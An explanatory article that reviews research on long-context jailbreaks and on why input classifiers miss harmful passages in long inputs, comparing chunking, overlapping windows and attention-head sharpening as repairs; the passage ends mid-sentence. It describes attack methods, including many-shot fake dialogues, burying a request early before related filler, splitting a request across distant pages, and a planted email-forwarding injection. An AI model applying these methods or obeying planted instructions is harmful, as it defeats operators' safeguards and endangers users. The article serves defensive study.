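# Defending language models against long-context attacks when input filters are not enough

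## What is a long-context attack, and what does an input filter do?

A large language model takes in a text and continues it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and many operators add an input filter, a separate program that screens what users send. In a long-context attack, an attacker tries to get past these safeguards by exploiting the length of the input. The attacker may bury a harmful request in pages of harmless text, scatter it in pieces through a document, or include so many examples of an assistant misbehaving that the model continues the pattern.

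Long-context attacks became possible as models began to accept longer inputs. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) trace the growth in input length from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 400,000 in GPT-5 and 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. A token is the unit of text a model works with, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. Inputs this long can hold a whole book, or several hundred worked examples of how to answer a forbidden question.

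### How a model processes a long input

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting the conversation so far, any documents and the answer it is writing. The work happens in two phases. During prefill the model processes the whole input and writes nothing. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. (Confusingly, "prefill" is also the name of an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. That is a different thing.)

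A language model is a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Attention lets the activation at one token draw on the activations at others by mixing them according to weights that add up to one. In most language models, a token cannot draw on the tokens after it. So if a harmful request comes at the start of an input and 20,000 tokens of filler follow, the filler cannot change the activations at the request. It can only change activations at later tokens, including those where the model begins to answer.

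### What an input classifier does

An input classifier, also called a guardrail, is a separate model that labels an input safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of how guardrails fail on long inputs, defines it as a function that maps a text to one of those two labels. The text can be the prompt alone or, when the guardrail checks outputs, the user's query joined to the model's response. Only checking the prompt alone can stop it before the main model writes anything.

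To label an input, the classifier usually computes a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks inputs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless inputs but lets more harmful ones through. Suppose a service gets a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier misses 10% of the harmful prompts and flags 1% of the harmless ones, so 10 attacks get through and about 10,000 harmless prompts are blocked. If the operator raises the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless prompts are flagged, about 1,000 are blocked, but the classifier may miss 40 attacks. Because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones, operators tend to set the threshold based on the false positive rate, and a figure for missed attacks means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

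A classifier can give one verdict on the whole input, or it can score each token or each window of, say, a few hundred tokens. In the second case, the operator needs an aggregation rule to combine the scores, and the choice of rule matters a great deal on long inputs. Suppose a harmful passage of 200 tokens scores 0.9 per token and sits among 19,800 harmless tokens that score 0.01 each. The average is about 0.02, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch, while the maximum is 0.9, which almost any threshold would catch. But if the operator uses the maximum, a single harmless token with a high score can get the whole input flagged, and a long document has more tokens that might do so. Scoring each window separately also ignores what the other windows contain.

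The averaging problem is a simple case of dilution, in which adding harmless text reduces the harmful passage's share of the input. *LongGuard* separates dilution from the effect of length itself, which may make a classifier less reliable even when the harmful share stays the same.

### The user and the outsider

Two kinds of attacker may abuse a long input, and one is the user. In a misuse attack, the user tries to get harmful output, for example by pasting in a chemistry textbook with a request for a way to make a nerve agent placed among its chapters. This attacker controls the whole input, sees every answer and can try again.

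The other attacker is an outsider who uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will process while working for somebody else. For example, an office worker might ask an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise an 80-page contract, and a line on page 60 might tell the assistant to forward her recent invoices to an outside address. This instruction is a problem because it comes from the attacker, not from her. Her own request is harmless, and the planted line may look harmless too, since forwarding mail is an ordinary task. A classifier trained to spot dangerous content may therefore find nothing to flag.

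Progress against outsiders who plant instructions in documents therefore need not carry over to attacks by users, or the reverse. A model could ignore every instruction planted in a contract and still comply with harmful requests from a persistent user. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", a remark quoted without figures by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (Willison 2026). This is a developer's claim about its own product, and it concerns attacks by outsiders.

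The attacks in the rest of this section are misuse attacks.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The best-known long-context jailbreak comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024). The prompt is a made-up dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its input, which also makes long prompts useful for legitimate work.

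With five examples the attack failed on Claude 2.0. With 256 it worked consistently. The team measured the curve in between by the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, which picks up changes long before that answer becomes likely enough to appear. On average this probability followed a power law:

$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. The left side is large when the harmful answer is improbable and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain, so the attacker wants it small. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the model learns from more examples in the context. $K$ is the value the curve approaches as the attacker adds examples. If $K$ is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

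With the invented values $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, a single example gives the harmful answer a probability of about 2%. Sixteen examples raise it to 37%, and 256 to 78%. If a developer doubles $C$, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. That is a real obstacle when the context window is small, but a minor one when it holds a million tokens. This matters because the fine-tuning in these experiments mostly changed the starting height, $C$, and left the exponent, $\alpha$, alone.

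On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. On requests for plainly dangerous help, the team tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens on Claude 2.0 and saw no plateau in the attack's effectiveness. Among models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. Harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions produced the same kind of curve, which suggests that a defence that flattened the curve for harmful content might also damage ordinary in-context learning.

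Two further results bear on input filters. Renaming or translating the labels that mark the speakers in the fake dialogue changed the starting height but left the exponent roughly the same, so a filter that looks for a particular dialogue format offers little protection. Examples from a broad mix of other topics also worked about as well as examples that matched the topic of the final question, though examples from a single unrelated topic failed.

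All of this concerns models from 2023, and the basic form of the attack needed API access because the consumer chat products of the time did not let users insert an invented conversation history. The attack does not need to fill a large context window. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, a defence paper from May 2026, the many-shot prompts averaged between about 1,650 and 5,330 tokens, including the short safety example that the defence adds. The models' context windows ranged from 8,000 to a million tokens.

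Why should examples outweigh training at all? Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat it as a matter of evidence. They picture a safety-trained model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, where training has made the harmful mode improbable without removing it. Each harmful example is evidence for the harmful mode. If $\lambda$ is the mode's prior probability and each of $k$ examples adds an average weight of evidence $w$, then by Bayes' rule

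$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful mode})}{P(\text{safe mode})} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\,w$$

If the harmful mode has a prior of one in a thousand and $w = 0.1$ (invented numbers again), the two modes are equally likely after about 69 examples, and the harmful mode has a probability above 99% after 128. Harmless examples have the opposite sign, so they make the harmful mode less likely. Examples on similar topics partly repeat one another, so each counts for less, which fits what Anil and colleagues saw with narrow and broad mixes.

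Zhang and colleagues report that attack success rises with the number and the share of harmful examples across several models that handle both images and text. Their evidence for the two modes is that a statistical mixture with two components fit the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B better than mixtures with one, three or four. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they collected the states under different mixes of examples, so the two clusters might just as easily reflect two kinds of prompt as two modes of the model. The simple formula also does not reproduce the power law. If every example carried the same weight, the curve would approach its floor exponentially, much faster than a power law does, so later examples presumably count for less than earlier ones.

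### A request buried in harmless text

A filter has something to find in a many-shot prompt, since most of the text is harmful. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that instead combines a single harmful request with a long, innocuous text on a related subject. The text contains no harmful examples and no answer to the request.

They tested it on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used a trained classifier to decide whether each answer fulfilled the request. The figures are percentages of requests fulfilled.

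| Model | Request alone | With long related text | Many-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 28.8 | 50.0 |

The effect is large on Llama, moderate on Qwen and small on Gemini, where the gain is about five requests in 80. On Mistral, the long text left the attacker slightly worse off because the model, though it refused less often, became less able to carry out the task. The many-shot column needs some caution because that prompt did far worse on Mistral than asking directly. Either a model of this size loses track of the request in a long run of examples, or the comparison used a weak version of the attack.

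The position of the harmful request strongly affected the attack's success. In inputs of 20,000 tokens, a request at the beginning succeeded most often. On Llama, success fell steadily as Shah and colleagues moved the request towards the end. On Qwen, success was lowest when the request was in the first half but away from the start. The model also refused least often there, apparently because it had failed to detect the request. A browser agent built on GPT-4o also complied more often with a harmful goal at the front of its prompt than with one at the end. People who build interfaces can apply this simply by putting the user's request after the document.

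The team offers two explanations for why placing the request early works, but tested neither directly. First, models may give more weight to nearby tokens as they write, and an early request is far away by the time the model starts its response. Second, safety training may consist mostly of requests followed immediately by refusals, so a request followed by a long document doesn't resemble the examples the model learned to refuse.

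The subject of the filler also mattered, at least on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model on which they report this comparison. Text on a related subject raised the success rate much more than unrelated web-page code did. They guess that related text draws the model's attention away from the request, while the model mostly ignores unrelated text.

Three of these four models are small, and all four are now old. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer ones. As a control condition, it placed 100 harmful requests word for word in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, then asked a neutral question about the whole context. The average safety ratio, which measures how often a model stayed safe, fell only from 100% without filler to 95% at the full length. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude 4.5 models stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to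 55%. So by the end of 2025, the better-defended models mostly stayed safe when a harmful request was buried in a long context but left intact. This was not the same attack, though, because the user's own question did not repeat the request. The same 15 models did much worse when the request was split into pieces.

### Is it the length or the content?

If harmless text can also get a model to answer harmful questions, the harmful examples in many-shot jailbreaking may not be what makes the attack work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) come close to that conclusion in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful questions that the models refused when asked plainly. Ahead of the questions, they filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material.

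To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples, the researchers built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, all with the same total length. The attack's success varied much more with length than with the number of examples, and it rose sharply near the full 128,000 tokens. When the researchers varied the content, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On those models, one example repeated hundreds of times also worked better than a varied set of harmful examples, and meaningless filler text in mock Latin worked as well as the harmful examples or better.

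In Kim and colleagues' tests, success was high at 512 to 1,024 tokens, dropped as the input grew, and rebounded near the limit of the window, which does not look like a smooth power law either. A broad mix of topics gave no consistent advantage over a single topic, which contradicts Anil and colleagues. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because they took their examples from public datasets, which developers may already have used to train their models, while the earlier team had a model without safety training write new ones.

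The finding on meaningless text also conflicts with the haystack study, in which unrelated filler had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Kim and colleagues put the harmful question at the end, where Shah and colleagues had the least success, and tested much longer inputs. Most important, their main experiments opened with an instruction that gave the model a role meant to loosen its restraints. With a neutral instruction, the models largely resisted, and the remaining effect was mainly the rebound near the end of the window. These results suggest that meaningless text can weaken a model's resistance to another jailbreak, and that length alone may do some damage near the limit of the window, but they don't show that any filler will make a model comply with any request.

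A later experiment makes it harder to argue strongly that length matters more than content. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, held the number of examples fixed, at up to 128, and varied the share that were harmful. They put 1,404 harmful questions to four models and counted how often each model failed to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, which should not happen if only the length of the context matters. Compliance stayed low throughout on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

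Dai and Patel also lengthened the input by adding harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones constant. The extra text made Llama and Gemma refuse more, as the evidence account predicts. It had no significant effect on OLMo and raised compliance very slightly on GPT-OSS-20B. The Llama-3.1-8B result is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found on the same model, but Dai and Patel used no role-playing instruction, and their longest inputs, at 128 examples of at most 2,000 characters each, were perhaps half as long. At tens of thousands of tokens, content probably affects compliance more than length does, but this is less clear near the limit of a context window.

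Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, by padding harmful tasks with random tokens. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started near 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting value according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. Fewer refusals did not mean more harm, because at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless versions of the tasks.

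## Why do input classifiers miss a harmful passage in a long input, and does cutting the input up help?

Developers train most input classifiers on short texts, so a classifier may not be a reliable backup if a model's refusals become less reliable over a long input. An 80-page contract is about 50,000 tokens long. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a family of open classifiers, most guardrails have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and its own models were trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens.

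*LongGuard* measured how well classifiers work at such lengths. It took about 15,200 short prompts and responses from 17 existing safety benchmarks, each labelled safe or unsafe. It then placed each text in neutral passages from English Wikipedia to make inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The labelled text stood at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Because the Wikipedia passages were harmless, the correct label for the whole input was always that of the inserted text.

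The main measure is unsafe recall, the percentage of inputs with a harmful passage that the classifier flags (100 minus the false negative rate). On average, it fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words. The classifiers differed widely, as these six show.

| Unsafe recall (%) at | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
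| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 (8B) | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

WildGuard went from catching most harmful passages to missing nearly all of them, and most of that drop had happened by 4,096 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model from OpenAI, lost only about 15 points over the whole range, so a classifier can judge a fairly long text in one pass without losing most of its ability to detect harm. It isn't clear why some classifiers hold up better. Writing out their reasoning doesn't protect them by itself, since GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also do this, and NemotronReasoning fell to 14.6%.

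The average falls at every length in the paper's results table, but the decline is not monotonic for every classifier, since NemotronGuard V2, NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 recover slightly on the longest inputs. The paper's 15 guardrails are 13 different models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard appear twice, once with their middle label, "controversial", counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. The averages of 76.0% and 25.1% leave out the two entries that count it as safe.

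Some misses occur because the classifier's answer can't be parsed as a verdict. At 32,768 words, this happened in 39.7% of cases for WildGuard and 36.0% for NemotronGuard V3, and the scoring counted every such answer as the wrong verdict. An operator could block these inputs, which would catch some attacks but also block many long harmless documents. Inputs of this length also exceed the 32,000-token window of WildGuard's underlying Mistral model, though that can't explain why WildGuard was already failing at 4,096 words.

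The classifiers did much better on harmless passages. The share they correctly passed rose in 11 of the 15 rows of the results table and by 1.3 points on average, although the paper's text gives this average as a fall. The rise is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that calls everything safe gets a perfect score on harmless inputs. From 16,384 words on, ShieldGemma did this, flagging 0% of harmful passages and passing 100% of harmless ones.

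### Dilution or length?

A 150-word harmful passage makes up more than half of a 256-word input but less than half a percent of a 32,768-word input. Lengthening the input in this test therefore also shrank the harmful share. To separate the two effects, the team built a control set in which they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole input, so the input grew but remained entirely harmful.

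In the control, unsafe recall fell 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the larger loss must come from dilution, because the two drops should have been similar if length were the main problem. But the control is imperfect because it repeats the same threat hundreds of times, which gives the classifier hundreds of copies to detect and is odd in itself. Recall might fall further on a normal harmful text of that length.

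Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, in effect ran the opposite control, holding the length fixed and varying the harmful share. They tested three general-purpose models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) rather than guardrails. Each model got a numbered list of unrelated sentences, mostly from social media and Wikipedia comments, and had to give the numbers of the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens. At a given length, recall rose as the harmful share went from 5% to 50%. Recall fell when they kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones. The effect of the harmful share looked the same at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens on Qwen and Mistral, whose context windows are large enough for such lists.

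The study tested rude and hateful sentences, not requests for dangerous help, and it placed them in random lists rather than connected text. Still, it found dilution in a different kind of model, on a different task and at lengths well inside the models' context windows. The models also missed implied abuse more often than explicit abuse, which suggests that a buried request may be even harder to catch when it is carefully worded.

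*LongGuard* repeated its test on six guardrails with fillers other than Wikipedia, and unsafe recall still fell between the shortest and longest inputs, by 41 points with real chat logs, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Documents that were not chosen for an attack can have a similar effect. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) examines retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's query. Adding them changed the verdicts of input guardrails in 10.9% of cases on average, and nearly three quarters of the changes were for the worse. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases. Two classifiers based on OpenAI's open models changed theirs less often than the Llama Guard family did, which matches the table above.

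The position of a harmful passage affects classifiers as well as the models they protect. In the *LongGuard* tests on prompts, recall was higher when the passage was at either end than when it was in the middle, and this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. Ghorbanpour and Fraser, using lists of 1,500 tokens, found that detection was generally best at the beginning and worst at the end. Both results favour the beginning, which is also where the haystack attack worked best against the main model. An attacker who puts the request first to get past the model's refusals therefore makes it easier for a classifier to find. Similarly, filler on a related topic strengthened the haystack attack on one model but raised the guardrails' recall by 2 to 4 points. These effects help defenders only a little, because the average classifier misses three passages in four.

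### From attention to the verdict

A guardrail of this kind is a language model that reads the input and then writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". It computes that choice at the last token of its input, so whatever it has computed about the harmful passage must reach that token through attention, either directly or through other tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so as filler is added, the harmful passage competes with more tokens for the same total.

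A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the harmful passage has $n$ tokens and the filler has $m$, and that the raw attention score of each harmful token exceeds that of each filler token by $g$. Because the model turns raw scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, the passage's share of the attention is

$$\frac{n}{n + m\,e^{-g}}$$

As an invented example, let $n = 200$ and $g = 3$, so that a harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token. The harmful passage gets 95% of the attention when there are 200 tokens of filler, but only 17% when there are 20,000, even though each harmful token still gets about 20 times the weight.

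*LongGuard* measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful passage in six guardrails. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this share fell by a factor of 3 to 5. That is much less than the 128-fold growth in the input, so the guardrails were still picking out the passage to some extent. In the control set, where the harmful passage filled the input, its share of the attention rose.

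The next step in the explanation is the logit margin. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next token, and the margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". The guardrail flags an input if the margin is above zero. As the harmless filler grew, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails, and in several of them it fell below zero for many harmful inputs. The margin did not shrink consistently in the control set, which suggests much of the 18-point loss there came from guardrails outside these six or from answers that could not be parsed.

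Attention, margin and recall were also correlated across 48 combinations of model and length, with partial correlations between 0.56 and 0.83 after the researchers controlled for length. To test for causation, they hid parts of inputs of 8,192 words or more from the guardrails. When they hid all the filler and left only the harmful passage visible, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24.0%.

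The guardrails flagged about a quarter of these inputs without access to the harmful passage, so something else must have triggered those flags. Something other than the passage presumably accounts for part of the 47.8% too.

A second intervention targeted attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel within each layer of a language model. In these guardrails, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage provided 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. The team selected a similar small group that attended strongly to the passage at every length and multiplied its attention to the passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while boosting randomly chosen heads did not help. The selected heads therefore affect the verdict, but boosting them recovered much less recall than removing the filler did.

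### Sharpening the heads, or cutting up the input

The researchers derived two repairs from this, neither of which requires retraining. Attention-head sharpening takes the small group of heads just described and divides their raw attention scores by a temperature below one, which widens the gaps between high and low scores. In the invented example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles $g$ from 3 to 6 and raises the passage's share of the attention in 20,000 tokens of filler from 17% to 80%. Operators don't need to know where the harmful passage is to use the method. It increases the attention on whatever text already scores highest in these heads, so it can't help when that is the wrong text. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, so operators can't use it on a classifier they can only call as an outside service.

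Chunked detection is a cruder method that cuts the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the classifier on each one, and flags the input if any chunk is classified as unsafe. A 150-word passage that the classifier missed among 32,768 words now takes up a large part of one chunk. This works with any classifier, including one whose internals the operator can't access.

In the team's tests, the settings for each repair depended on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. The classifier judged the whole input first, and an "unsafe" verdict was final. The table gives averages for six guardrails. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and is high only when both are high.

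| Test set | Measure (%) | No repair | Sharpened heads | Chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| | False positive rate | 16.9 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| Long responses (Qwen3Guard test) | F1 | 51.8 | 71.4 | 78.5 |
| | False positive rate | 26.3 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| Long responses (ReasoningShield test) | F1 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| | False positive rate | 24.9 | 15.8 | 23.7 |
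| Many-shot prompts | Unsafe recall | 73.6 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| Haystack prompts | Unsafe recall | 65.0 | 75.2 | 81.3 |

Cutting the input into chunks catches more harmful passages on every test set. On inputs of 32,768 words, the guardrails had an F1 of 40%. The best chunk size raised it to 78%, and the best sharpening raised it to 56%. Chunking mainly helped guardrails that were performing poorly. Averaged over the five test sets, it added about 40 points for each of the two NemotronGuard models, under 2 for Qwen3Guard and nothing for PolyGuard.

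The 100% on many-shot prompts is the least informative result in the table. Both attack sets contain only attacks, so a program that flagged everything would also score 100% on them, and neither can measure false alarms. Many-shot prompts are also the easiest case for chunking, because nearly every chunk contains an example of an assistant answering a harmful question. Before the repair, one guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 10.6% of these prompts. In 88.1% of cases it did not output a valid verdict, because the examples in the prompt had diverted it from its task.

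In the paper's appendix, chunking lowered the share of harmless inputs in the Wikipedia set that got through from 83.1% to 70.6%, and sharpening lowered it to 78.1%. Both repairs let an "unsafe" verdict stand, so neither can turn a false alarm into a pass. Yet the false positive rate fell in three of the six comparisons in the table. Those falls must come from unparseable answers, which counted as errors and which the repairs replaced with proper verdicts. These replacements probably also offset some of the new false alarms elsewhere, so the repairs may cause more false alarms than the figures show.

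F1 also makes a repair that flags more inputs look better than it would be in practice, because about 58% of the inputs in the Wikipedia set are harmful, while almost none are in a real service. At a million prompts a day, a false positive rate of 29.4% would block about 294,000 harmless prompts, compared with 169,000 without the repair. Either number would be intolerable. The false positive rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benchmarks include many harmless prompts that developers wrote or chose to look alarming, but an F1 of 82% is still little evidence that a filter is usable.

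The repairs take fairly little compute. At 32,768 words, chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single pass, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many.

### Where to cut

Cutting an input into separate chunks may split a harmful passage, leaving only part of it in each chunk. *HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this with overlapping windows. A window of 1,024 tokens moves forward 512 tokens at a time, so any passage of up to 512 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. As in chunked detection, one unsafe window is enough to flag the input.

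Overlapping the windows requires extra passes. An input of 10,000 tokens needs 19 windows of this size. The paper's example uses windows of 4,096 tokens, which reduces the number to four. But these windows are more than three times as long as anything in the classifier's training data, so some of the dilution may return within each one. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends the method mainly for monitoring after the fact, because of the delay. This can help an operator find and ban an abusive user, but only after the model has answered.

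A smaller window makes a harmful passage a larger share of what the classifier reads, but it also removes more of the context that can show a sentence is harmless. Someone who reads only "add the accelerant along the wall" can't tell an arsonist's question from a fire investigator's report. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, Llama-3-8B found 98.4% of the toxic sentences in one dataset when it judged them one at a time, but only 28.4% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. When it judged many sentences together, it flagged roughly the right number, though often the wrong ones. The surrounding text made the model miss more toxic sentences but raise fewer false alarms, and chunking reverses both effects.

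### Many chunks, many chances for a false alarm

The rule that any flagged chunk condemns the whole input causes a further problem on long inputs. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless chunk in a thousand, which would be excellent by current standards, and suppose its errors are independent. The probability that a harmless input of $N$ chunks gets flagged is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

An input of 32,768 words makes 64 chunks of 512 words, and the false positive rate for the whole input is 6.2%. A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, or 1,465 chunks, which raises the rate to 77%. To keep the rate at 1% for an input that long, the classifier could wrongly flag only about seven chunks in a million. An operator would have to raise the threshold a lot to achieve this, and the classifier would then miss more harmful chunks. Confirming that the error rate was that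 low would take hundreds of thousands of harmless chunks.

In practice, however, errors on chunks from the same document are correlated, because the chunks share a subject, style and vocabulary. A toxicology textbook, for example, may set off the classifier repeatedly. Suppose 1% of documents cover sensitive subjects like this, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their chunks and none from other documents. It still flags one chunk in a thousand on average. But with 64 chunks per document, it flags nearly every sensitive document and no others, so the false positive rate is about 1%, not the 6.2% that independent errors would produce. The rate is still about 1% with 1,465 chunks.

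When false positives cluster in the same documents, the filter wrongly flags fewer documents overall, but the errors fall on the same people. A toxicologist who works with long documents would have nearly all of them blocked, and an average over all users would hardly show it. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of chunks, the rate for 64-chunk documents can be anywhere from 0.1%, if it always flags either all of a document's chunks or none, to 6.4%, if it never flags two in the same document. Independent errors give a rate close to the upper limit. An operator can't calculate the true rate from the error rate per chunk and has to measure it on whole documents.

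The *LongGuard* results show that false positives increase with the number of chunks and that errors are correlated across chunks. With 512-word chunks, the false positive rate rose from 14.2% for one chunk to 22.2% for eight and 34.9% for 64. With 64-word chunks, it reached 75.5% on the longest inputs, which had 512 chunks each. If errors were independent, the rise from one 512-word chunk to eight would mean that each added chunk had about a 1.4% chance of causing a false positive. At that rate, 64 chunks would give a false positive rate of about 64%, nearly twice the measured rate. Some of the gap may come from averaging over six guardrails with different error rates, so it isn't a clean measure of correlation.

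There is reason to expect more false alarms in practice, where documents aren't screened in advance. Before building the inputs, the team removed every piece of Wikipedia text that any of a set of guardrails flagged as unsafe, and those guardrails came from the same list of models as the ones being tested. This was sensible because the team needed to be certain the filler was harmless, but it also removed the harmless text most likely to cause false alarms.

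Operators could require two flagged chunks instead of one, which would reduce false alarms but let through a harmful request short enough to fit in one chunk. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026), a method for long responses, parses a text into segments and uses the discourse relations between them to combine the safety scores that an existing guardrail gives to each. Zhang and Wan report better detection of harmful content and significantly fewer false positives, a combination that the any-chunk rule doesn't achieve.

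Misses are also correlated across overlapping windows. The classifier checks most passages twice, but careful wording that gets a request through in one window will probably get it through in the next. *LongGuard* did not test an attacker who knew about the chunking and wrote the request accordingly.

### A request that no chunk contains

Everything so far assumes that the harmful passage is harmful when read alone, but an attacker can split a request across passages that each look harmless. For example, an attacker could ask on page 3 of a long document how to make "the compound in appendix B", and put only the name of a nerve agent in appendix B, 90 pages later. One chunk would then contain a question about an unnamed compound, and another would contain a name that appears in encyclopedias. A classifier that judges each chunk separately would be right to pass both, and changing its threshold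 would not help, because neither chunk contains the full request.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes this attack, in which every region of the input looks safe on its own, and claims that its sliding windows catch it. The paper gives no figures for that claim, which can hold only if the parts fall within one window. With windows of 1,024 tokens, an attacker needs to place the parts about two pages apart to avoid this.

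Zhang and Wan's method doesn't obviously help either, since it combines chunk scores, and here every score is low. The scores don't preserve the details that connect one chunk to another. Larger chunks bring the parts back together, but also restore the dilution that chunking was meant to prevent. Judging the whole input in one pass keeps the parts together too, which is a reason to want classifiers like GPT-OSS-SafeGuard that stay accurate on long inputs. But *LongGuard* tested only intact passages, and a classifier that can find a harmful paragraph in 30,000 words may still be unable to recognize one whose parts are scattered through the input.

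A possible compromise is to pass on more than a score from each chunk. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attacks whose intent is spread over many turns of a conversation. The detector encodes each turn separately as a compact vector, and a second, lightweight module then classifies the turns together, so the detector never has to process the full conversation at once. The same design could in principle work on the chunks of a document. Its success would depend on whether the vector for a routine line in an appendix keeps the one detail that matters, even when nothing in that chunk marks it as important.

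## What if every part of the input is harmless on its own?

A filter that scores each window of the input separately can miss a request that an attacker splits between page 3 and a distant appendix, even if every score is correct. Suppose a family shares an assistant, and one parent wants a filter to block any message that reveals a surprise party on Friday. Somebody adds the words "surprise", "party" and "Friday" to a 40,000-token file of household notes, in numbered entries thousands of tokens apart, and ends the file by asking the assistant to read out those three entries. Even with overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, no window contains two of the words, and each word is ordinary, since the notes also mention a Friday delivery and a restaurant table for a party of four.

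Each score depends only on its own window, and the aggregation rule receives only the scores, not the text. If "party" and "Friday" score as low as the words around them, a file with the hidden message produces the same list of scores as a file without it, so no aggregation rule can distinguish the two.

An operator might try giving each fragment a slightly raised score and adding the scores up. This can work when the fragments are rare in ordinary text, but not when the harm depends on which fragments go together. Suppose one part of the file names an event, either the party or a dentist appointment, and another part names a day, either Friday or Monday. The party is on Friday, and the appointment, which is also a secret, is on Monday. The filter should block the two files that give the right day and pass the two that give the wrong one. But whatever scores $s$ the four words get,

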